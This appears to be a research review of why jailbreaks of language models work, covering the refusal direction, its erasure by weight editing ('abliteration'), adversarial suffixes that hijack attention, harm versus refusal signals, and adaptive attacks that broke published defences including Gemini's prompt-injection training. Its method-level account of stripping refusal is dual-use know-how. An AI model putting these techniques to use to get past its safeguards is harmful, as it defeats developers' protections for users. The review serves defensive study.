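# Does explaining why attacks on language models work help defenders more than attackers?

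## What does it mean to explain an attack on a language model?

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous collections of text, which teach them a lot that their developers don't want to share with every user. Developers therefore use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) lists several forms of jailbreak, including role-play, translation and strings of text found by automated search.

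Much of the research on jailbreaks covers only whether they work. A smaller body of work examines the model's internal computation to explain why. Such an explanation could help developers fix a weakness, but it could also help attackers exploit it. Whether these explanations have helped one side more than the other depends partly on what counts as an explanation, so some terms need defining first.

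The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Each rate applies to one attack on one model, as scored by one grader, and rates vary widely. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models and had another language model grade the answers. The median method succeeded on between 2% and 26% of requests, depending on the model. The best method succeeded on more than 90% of requests on the most vulnerable model, but on only 14% on the most resistant.

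All five were open-weight models, whose parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and change. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only send text and read the replies. This matters for explanations because attackers can inspect everything inside an open-weight model that defenders can, while normally only the company that runs a closed model can see inside it.

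### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer draws on information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

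Researchers treat an activation *h* of several thousand numbers as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in the space is an arrow *v*. The dot product *h·v*, which multiplies *h* and *v* number by number and adds the results, measures how far the point lies along the arrow. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions, so that a larger *h·v* means more of the concept. The best-known example here is the refusal direction, which runs from the average activation on harmless requests to the average on harmful ones.

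A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind computes sigmoid(*w·h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The sigmoid converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, which the probe outputs as a probability, such as the probability that a jailbreak will succeed. Since *w* defines a direction in activation space, training this kind of probe amounts to looking for a direction that separates two sets of examples.

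### Pattern, cause and components

Researchers use the word "explain" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that something measurable inside the model accompanies successful attacks. For example, Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using only the model's activation at the end of the prompt. The probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. But on an attack method left out of the training data, their accuracy averaged under 70% for most models and often fell below chance. The probes had apparently learned features of particular attacks, and little that jailbreaks have in common.

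An internal pattern may correlate with an attack's success without causing it. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared the internal computation of a Llama 2 chat model on harmless prompts and on 30 attacks, four of which succeeded. Of the four measures of internal change they tried, one, the shift in the strongest chains of influence inside the model, correlated with success (r = 0.46). But switching off the three internal features that looked most responsible for each successful attack did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. Wagle and colleagues conclude that the weakness is spread over many pathways. Another possibility is that the features they switched off did not contribute to the attacks' success, and four cases are too few to tell.

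To test whether a pattern in a model's activations causes its behaviour, researchers change the activations, usually by steering or patching. Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed for a different prompt. If the behaviour then changes as predicted, what they changed helps cause it. When Kirch and colleagues used their probes to push activations one way, the attack success rate nearly doubled. When they pushed the other way, it fell about as much as it would have with extra safety training. The same explanation was therefore useful for both attack and defence, with little more than the sign of the push changed.

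Kumar and Ahuja use patching to explain one jailbreak at a time, because different jailbreaks may work for different reasons. They start with a plain request that the model refuses, a jailbreak version that it answers, and a large dictionary of directions, most of which a person can name. For each token of the jailbreak and each direction, their method estimates how much replacing that one value with the value from the plain request would move the model's first output token toward the original refusal. It makes the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculates, and repeats. On a Llama chat model, an average of six changes restored refusal, while earlier methods generally failed even after twenty.

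That is good evidence that the six changes are enough to restore refusal, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak worked by altering those six values, since changing some other set might restore it equally well. Failed interventions are ambiguous too. As Kumar and Ahuja point out about steering, too small a push changes nothing and too large a push produces nonsense, so a failure can simply mean that *α* was badly chosen.

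The most demanding kind of explanation specifies which components produce the effect, and how. Kumar and Ahuja mention researchers who located a few attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose removal weakens refusal, and class this as localization because it shows where refusal happens but not why a given jailbreak got past it. A full account would trace the steps from the prompt to the answer.

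Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, includes an attempt at such a chain for a failed jailbreak. The prompt spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one, and a Claude Haiku model refused. Earlier tracing had suggested that the model refuses the plainly worded request because it represents the idea of *making* a bomb. In the new trace that idea was missing, and the word "bomb" by itself activated the features for harmful requests. This implied that the verb should hardly matter, so the researchers changed "make" to "detect". The model refused this harmless question too, with a sentence about not giving advice on creating explosives. The original refusal looked ordinary and gave no sign that the model was reacting to the word "bomb" alone. The researchers could not trace the cause further back than error terms, the part of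 the computation that the method does not capture, so they could only speculate about why the spelled-out word triggers a refusal.

A behavioural explanation describes an attack by its text, without looking inside the model. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labels prompts by readable features, such as the number of steps in the task, and infers which of these features lead to jailbreaks. Like an internal explanation, this is a causal claim, but the causes are properties of the prompt. The paper uses the results for both attack and defence. Someone who can only chat with a closed model can build this kind of explanation, so an internal explanation has to be more useful than a behavioural one. If knowing which kinds of wording succeed is enough to write a better filter or a better attack, then studying the activations added nothing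 of practical value.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Whether a defence works depends heavily on who tests it. A static test runs the defence against a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker starts after the defence is complete and uses knowledge of it.

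*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on an attack related to the jailbreak. The attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that the model later reads on a user's behalf. The team trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions, then tested it on 1,799 prompts carrying attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on the older model but succeeded only 18% of the time on the new one. When the team tuned new attacks to Gemini 2.5, the best of them succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario. The two tests cover different tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the team acknowledges that the first test alone would have misled it. Tuning does not always help the attacker. In an earlier round with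 eight defences added to Gemini 2.0, the tuned attack did at least as well as the ready-made one in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other 8, which is a reason to test with both kinds of attack.

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the defence, because designs leak and are slow to replace. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning and consider tests against attackers who do not know the defence to be of very limited use. They do allow small secrets, like the key to a cipher, provided that the defender can easily replace the secret and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet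 this standard, but a fixed number added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. A direction in activation space fits the standard poorly, because anyone can compute it for an open-weight model, and the developer of a closed model might have to retrain the model to change it.

Carlini and colleagues were writing about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and most of the many defences that followed were soon broken. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and broke every one. Almost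 all thirteen had come with an adaptive test, but defenders often reused an attack tailored to some earlier defence. To break them, Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which part was weak, and attacked it with well-known tools. Understanding each defence was enough to break it, without a new theory of why neural networks fail.

Language-model research has repeated much of this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Human contestants also succeeded in every case they were given, often with little information about the system. Nasr and colleagues note that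 one approach from the image era did last. Training a model on attacks generated afresh throughout training gave real protection against the kinds of attack it covered. This method works from inputs and outputs and does not require an explanation of the model's internals.

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and evaluate than the attacks of the previous decade. An attack on an image classifier typically succeeds if it changes the picture by less than a set amount and the classifier gives the wrong label. Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on a grader judging the answer harmful, and automated graders make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

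AI systems can now automate some adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate them, because each defence needed a human to work out its weak point. By 2025, *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of a collection of real image-classifier defences. *Claudini* (2026) treats attacks devised by AI agents as the minimum that any new defence should withstand.

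### Four questions to ask of each case

A paper can cite an explanation that its method doesn't depend on, so the first step in assessing any attack or fix is to check whether it needed the explanation. One test is whether someone could write down the method without it. A defence that edits a direction in the model's activations can't be specified until that direction is known, but a filter can be trained on transcripts without any explanation of why the attacks work. Methods also differ in how strong an explanation they need. A monitor can rely on a pattern for as long as the pattern holds, but repairing the fault itself requires knowing its cause.

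It is harder to tell whether the attack or fix would have appeared without the explanation. The best evidence is that someone reached the same result earlier, or by working only from the model's behaviour. The example of the human contestants suggests that attackers, at least, usually have another way to find attacks.

Any account of whether a defence survived adaptive attacks has to specify the attacker's access, because a defence may work against people who can only send text and fail against people who have the weights.

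A defense can be in use even if it fails an adaptive test, as the Gemini training shows. Google DeepMind trained the model on successful attacks paired with corrected responses, without using any theory of what the attacks did inside the model. The training cut the success of adaptive attacks by about 47% on average but left the calendar scenario almost as vulnerable as before. Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 still included this training as one of several layers of protection.

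## What is the refusal direction, and how well does it explain refusal?

Most research that looks inside models to explain jailbreaks builds on one study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first tried to trace the components that make chat models refuse, but got only a rough outline. They then tested a simpler idea, that harmful requests of every kind shift a model's activations in the same direction, and that the model refuses when the shift is large enough. They found such a direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

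### Computing the direction

The method, difference-in-means, takes two averages and a subtraction. The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, when the model has processed the whole request. At a given layer and token, the direction is

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

where *μ* is the average activation over the harmful instructions and *ν* the average over the harmless ones. Dividing *r* by its own length gives *r̂*, an arrow of length 1. The dot product *h·r̂* then scores any new request with activation *h*. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different *r*, so for each model the team kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

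Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two harmless requests give (3, −2) and (5, −4), which average (4, −3). Two harmful ones give (6, 1) and (8, 1), which average (7, 1). Then *r* = (7, 1) − (4, −3) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (4, 2) scores 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0.

| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
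| Harmless 2 | (5, −4) | −0.2 |
| Harmful 1 | (6, 1) | 4.4 |
| Harmful 2 | (8, 1) | 5.6 |
| New request | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

The score puts the new request close to the harmful ones, although its first number alone would have placed it among the harmless.

### Erasing it and adding it

To test whether the direction causes refusal, the team intervened in two ways. Erasing the direction removes an activation's score and leaves everything else in place:

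*h′* = *h* − (*h·r̂*)*r̂*

In the example, the new request moves from (4, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), which scores zero. The harmless requests barely move because their scores were close to zero. The opposite intervention adds *r* itself, which would move the average harmless request from (4, −3) to (7, 1), the average harmful request's position.

Erasing the direction made all 13 models largely stop refusing a standard set of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its replies that a separate safety model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. A few replies stayed harmless without being refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

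Together the two tests give strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe it as both necessary and sufficient, though one of their own results suggests that it is not always necessary. They made the erasure permanent by editing the weights, an operation that others soon named abliteration, and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. For three Llama 2 models, the attack succeeded on only 4% to 23% of requests with the developer's default system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), and on 61% to 80% without it. For three Qwen models, the success rate was 75% to 84% with or without their default prompt, and it stayed high when the team gave two of them Llama 2's prompt. Llama 2 could apparently still withhold harmful answers without the direction when its system prompt told it to.

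The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most differences across the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

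Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse. One question was why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Neither reply is a refusal, so erasing the direction seems to have also removed some of the model's tendency to contradict the user.

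The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers manipulate the direction, as the team acknowledges. They computed it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or it might not match any concept a person could easily name. They call the study "more of an existence proof" than a careful account of how to find the best direction.

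### Why one suffix worked

The team also used the direction to examine a jailbreak called an adversarial suffix, a string of text, usually gibberish, that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. An automated search finds these strings. The team ran Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model they tested, on 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the final activation and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

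The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend mainly to the words of the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. This suggests that the suffix diverts the heads from the harmful words, so they add less to the refusal direction, the score drops, and the model answers.

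The erasing tests support the last step, but the earlier steps rest on measurements alone, without interventions to test them. The evidence also comes from one small model, Qwen 1.8B, and one suffix. The team chose this suffix from 100 it had generated because it worked on an unusually wide range of requests, so it may not be typical even for that model.

Later work has filled part of the gap. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied more than a thousand suffixes across three newer models, with most of the suffixes tested on one model. They found that effective suffixes dominate the last tokens before the reply, leaving the harmful request with little influence there. Successful attacks failed when information from the suffix was blocked from reaching those tokens. They used this finding both to strengthen such attacks and to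 weaken them, but their explanation covers only this family of jailbreaks.

### Many directions that control refusal

If refusal really ran through one direction, an arrow at right angles to it should make no difference. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many that do. Instead of averaging activations, they used an optimiser to search for directions that pass the same two tests, erasing and adding, while leaving replies to harmless requests as they were. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of arrows

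*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λₙbₙ*, with every *λ* at or above zero

where the *b*'s are arrows at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane.

To see how this can happen, suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, measured along perpendicular directions, add up to more than 6. Harmless requests score 0 on both signals, and harmful requests score 5 on both, for a total of 10. Erasing either signal from a harmful request leaves a total of 5, so the model answers. Adding 7 of either signal to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Both directions therefore pass both tests, and so does every direction between them. The difference in means points halfway between the two, so someone who computed only the difference in means would find one direction that controls refusal perfectly, even though the model uses two signals.

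Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported more dimensions. One possible reason is that their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the smallest one tested.

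In real models, unlike the invented one, later layers mix directions that earlier layers kept separate. When the team erased one refusal direction, the activations also became less aligned in later layers with a second direction at right angles to it. Erasing the second direction had the same effect on the first. The team therefore used a stricter standard, under which two directions count as independent only if erasing one leaves the alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this standard. Each new one was weaker than the last, but in the smallest Gemma 2 model, erasing four or more together removed more refusals than erasing the original difference-in-means direction.

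An optimiser might find directions that affect refusal when a researcher manipulates them but play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that text in the prompt can suppress one of the independent directions. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that the search aimed at example replies the team had produced by manipulating the original direction, which may have steered it towards variants of one mechanism. Yet the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions, so part of the earlier drop came from whatever else the simple average had picked up.

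### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes. Others are unrelated to harm, such as refusals of requests that leave out necessary information or assume that the model has a body. The 11 directions differed considerably. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to right angles.

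But the directions had nearly the same effect when the team added them to the activations. At the strength chosen for Gemma 2, every one of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker in the other two models. Refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, but the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was also the same at lower strengths. The refusals differed in wording. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm.

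Erasing directions gave less consistent results. On a pool of refused requests from all categories, erasing one category's direction overturned fewer than 20% of refusals in 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues also report that erasing their general safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse, while the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that erasing the same direction overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals in the pool from all categories, so the mixed direction's success is the more reliable result.

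Geometry accounts for part of that success. If 11 directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every other, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each of them. Averaging reduces what is specific to each category and keeps what the categories share. Arditi and colleagues also drew their harmful instructions from several datasets, which may help explain why their direction worked so broadly.

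Joad and colleagues looked for what the categories have in common using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A small core of entries recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles or subjects. On this account, each category's direction is a different mix of the core and more specific entries, so adding any of these directions adds some of the core.

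*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It compared refusing because a request is unsafe with refusing because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The study used 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, one for each type of refusal and a harmless counterpart for each, so that topic and phrasing could not explain the result. In six models, the two refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. But a probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers determine the reason.

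### What the direction leaves out

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports this pattern in some less widely used languages, where signs of harm are present in the activations but do not reach the refusal direction strongly enough to produce a refusal.

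*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces the origin of the refusal direction in OLMo-3, a model whose developer also publishes versions saved during training. The model developed directions that track moral content while learning from ordinary text, and later training rotated them once without rebuilding them. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the model before chat and safety training. Erasing it cut refusals from 25% of test requests to none and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all to the broader moral content. This would explain why refusal is so easy to remove, although the swapping experiment, which is the most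 direct evidence, covers only one model.

Some newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which adds a step between the signal of harm and the refusal. None of the 13 models from 2024 did this by design. One newer model that does is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson found that its refusals also respond to a signal of harm, but that its chain of thought can cause or prevent a refusal.

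Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested what the written reasoning contributes in another such model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. With the original reasoning held fixed, the push reversed 39% to 43% of refusals, depending on where they had computed the direction. With the reasoning removed, it reversed 70%, and when the model wrote new reasoning during the push, it reversed 94%. When they kept the new reasoning but stopped the push, the model still answered 48% of the requests. One direction could still control refusal in this model, but much of its effect came through the reasoning that the model wrote.

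### Building a fix on one direction

Controlling a behaviour requires much less knowledge of its causes than explaining it does. In the invented model with two signals, erasing one stops refusal, even though the other is intact and equally important. The tests on the 13 models show that the refusal direction is a good place to intervene, but not that it is the only one, because many other directions might also pass both tests.

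This hardly matters to someone who wants to remove refusal from a model, because they need only one direction that works, but a defender has to worry about all of them. If a developer fixed the first signal in the invented model at 5 for every harmful request, an attacker could still suppress the second, which would bring the total down to 5, below the threshold, and get an answer. So a defence that trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is erased needs testing against attacks on other directions, including ones its designers did not compute.

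Strengthening the direction has a different drawback. Joad and colleagues found that it made models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, whichever of the 11 versions of the direction they used. It increases refusal in general but does not make the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

A monitor that checked only the refusal score would also miss at least one kind of attack. When the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied worked, the request's refusal score had fallen to the level of a harmless request. A monitor for harmfulness might do better, because an earlier study that they cite extracted a direction for harm and found that suffixes barely affected it.

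A more ambitious repair would make refusal depend on more of what the model already represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that OLMo-3 represents plenty of information that refusal could use, but we don't yet know whether using it would make refusal harder to remove.

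## Do successful attacks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model?

When the adversarial suffix worked on Qwen 1.8B, the harmful request's refusal score fell to about the level of a harmless one. In 2024 several research groups proposed that jailbreaks in general have a similar effect. They noted that a model's activations on harmful requests gather in one region and its activations on harmless requests in another. They suggested that a successful jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards the harmless region, and the model then answers the request as it would a harmless one.

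This leaves open what has gone wrong inside the model. It may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so but comply anyway. Defenders need to know which, because only in the second case does the model still contain a signal of harm that they could use.

### Jailbreaks cluster by type

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four open-weight chat models, then focused on the types that worked well. For each request, they subtracted the activation without the jailbreak from the activation with it, measuring both at a middle layer, on the tag that marks the end of the user's instruction. They plotted the differences with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. Each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster, including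 a type made of gibberish suffixes, even though each request had a different suffix made for it.

The average difference for each type is called its jailbreak vector. The vectors for different types were moderately similar, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. To test whether this similarity mattered, Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one of the vectors while the model ran. Each vector also blocked jailbreaks of other types, cutting their success rate from 100% to below 14% on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate at 57% to 71%. Adding a jailbreak vector weakened the model's refusal of plain harmful requests. The types therefore shared something that affects refusal, even though they formed separate clusters.

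Jailbreaks may work by making the model represent harmful requests as less harmful. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, and found that successful jailbreaks made activations less similar to this direction in most of the models they tested. But the types of jailbreak with the largest drops in similarity were not the most successful, and one role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to a Qwen model despite a fairly small drop. The researchers call their study correlational and suggest that jailbreaks may also succeed in other ways.

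### Clusters in an artificial language

A jailbreak of a real model changes many things at once. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which they could control the differences. Each input combined an operation with text to perform it on, as "design a bicycle" does. Whether an input counted as harmful depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is harmful while "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. The researchers trained a small model on the language, then taught it to respond to harmful inputs with a blank token, which stood in for a refusal.

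They measured clustering by comparing two distances. If *μ*ₛ is the average activation on harmless inputs and *μ*ᵤ the average on harmful ones, an input with activation *a* scores

*τ* = ‖*a* − *μ*ᵤ‖ − ‖*a* − *μ*ₛ‖

where ‖ ‖ means length. The score is positive when the input lies nearer to the harmless average. Safety training pulled the scores of harmful and harmless inputs apart, and stronger training methods pulled them further. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models showed the same clustering. In the artificial language, the team then examined successful attacks of several kinds. The weakest kind had worked 31.5% of the time against one of the trained models and the strongest 97.2%. The stronger the attack, the closer its activations came to those of harmless inputs.

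Jain and colleagues traced the clusters to Δ*W*, a small change that safety training made to the weights. It acted strongly on harmful inputs and had almost no effect on harmless inputs or successful attacks. When the team enlarged Δ*W* beyond its trained size, the model with the weakest safety training resisted jailbreaks better and still handled harmless inputs well. This is good evidence that Δ*W* produces refusal in the small model. It is weaker evidence about real jailbreaks, which the attacks in the artificial language imitate only loosely.

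### Linking the clusters to attention heads

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied them to seven kinds of successful jailbreak. In the early layers, where the probes were least accurate, they classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last layers, the result depended on the attack. The probes still classified some jailbreaks as harmless, but in Llama 2 7B they classified two kinds as harmful again, even though the model answered those requests.

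The team also found an attention head in Llama 2 7B that favours words such as "sorry" and another that favours the opening words of an answer. All five models they studied had a similar pair. The more harmless a jailbreak was by the probe's score, the more it tended to shift the balance from the refusal head to the answer head, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the models. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words they scored the heads on.

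The figures for individual attacks are harder to explain in a single way. Two of the seven kinds of attack left the refusing head in Llama 2 7B at full strength but raised the answering head from about zero to 98% of its level on harmless requests. Some replies began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. An attack can apparently succeed by strengthening the model's tendency to answer without weakening its tendency to refuse.

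### Registering harm and answering anyway

All of these studies treated nearness to the harmful group as a sign that the model represents a request as harmful. But models usually refuse the requests in that group, so the groups might reflect refusal instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two using harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, none of them jailbreaks. It checks which group each request is closer to.

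At the last token of the user's instruction, requests grouped inside the model by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A few tokens later, after the formatting that a chat system adds to the end of each message, they grouped by whether the model would refuse them. The team compared these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing formatting was missing.

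The reversal could still mean that the model misjudges the harm by the time it reaches the later token. To test this, the team added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request now calls for the word that normally begins an answer, and a harmless one for the word that sounds like a refusal. In ordinary use, a push along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse. Here, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* illustrates with one request of each kind, the two had different effects:

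| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The refusal direction led to "No" whether or not that was the correct answer, as one would expect if it just favoured refusing words. The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a changed judgement would. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. In jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak.

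This weakens part of the evidence from 2024. Ball and colleagues measured harm at the tag that ends the instruction, where the refusal signal is strong. To validate their harmfulness direction, they showed that adding it caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction does too. When they instead used a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, jailbreaks reduced the harm signal less in three of the four models. The probes in *JailbreakLens* also read the last token, and for two of the three probe types the direction translated into words such as "sure" and "cannot". These probes may have detected an upcoming refusal more than harmfulness.

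### What each account means for a defender

If jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model, a monitor that checks the activations for signs of harm will miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse. The developer then has to teach the model to recognize disguised harmful requests, for instance by training it on examples of them. This training requires many examples but no knowledge of the activations.

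If the model represents a request as harmful but answers anyway, the developer can use that internal signal to detect the attack. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests as harmful or harmless using the model's internal state at the last token of the instruction. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against a Qwen 2 model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag harmful text. The harm signal also changed very little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They knew from the explanation which token to read, although someone who tried every token might have found it too. The tests were static, so they don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to lower the harm signal.

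### Different attacks take different routes

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, suggest that each account is right about some attacks. They measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of successful jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal. Jailbreaks that disguised the request as code lowered both. Jailbreaks that reworded the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, which neither account predicts. The model answered these too, so a high refusal signal did not guarantee a refusal.

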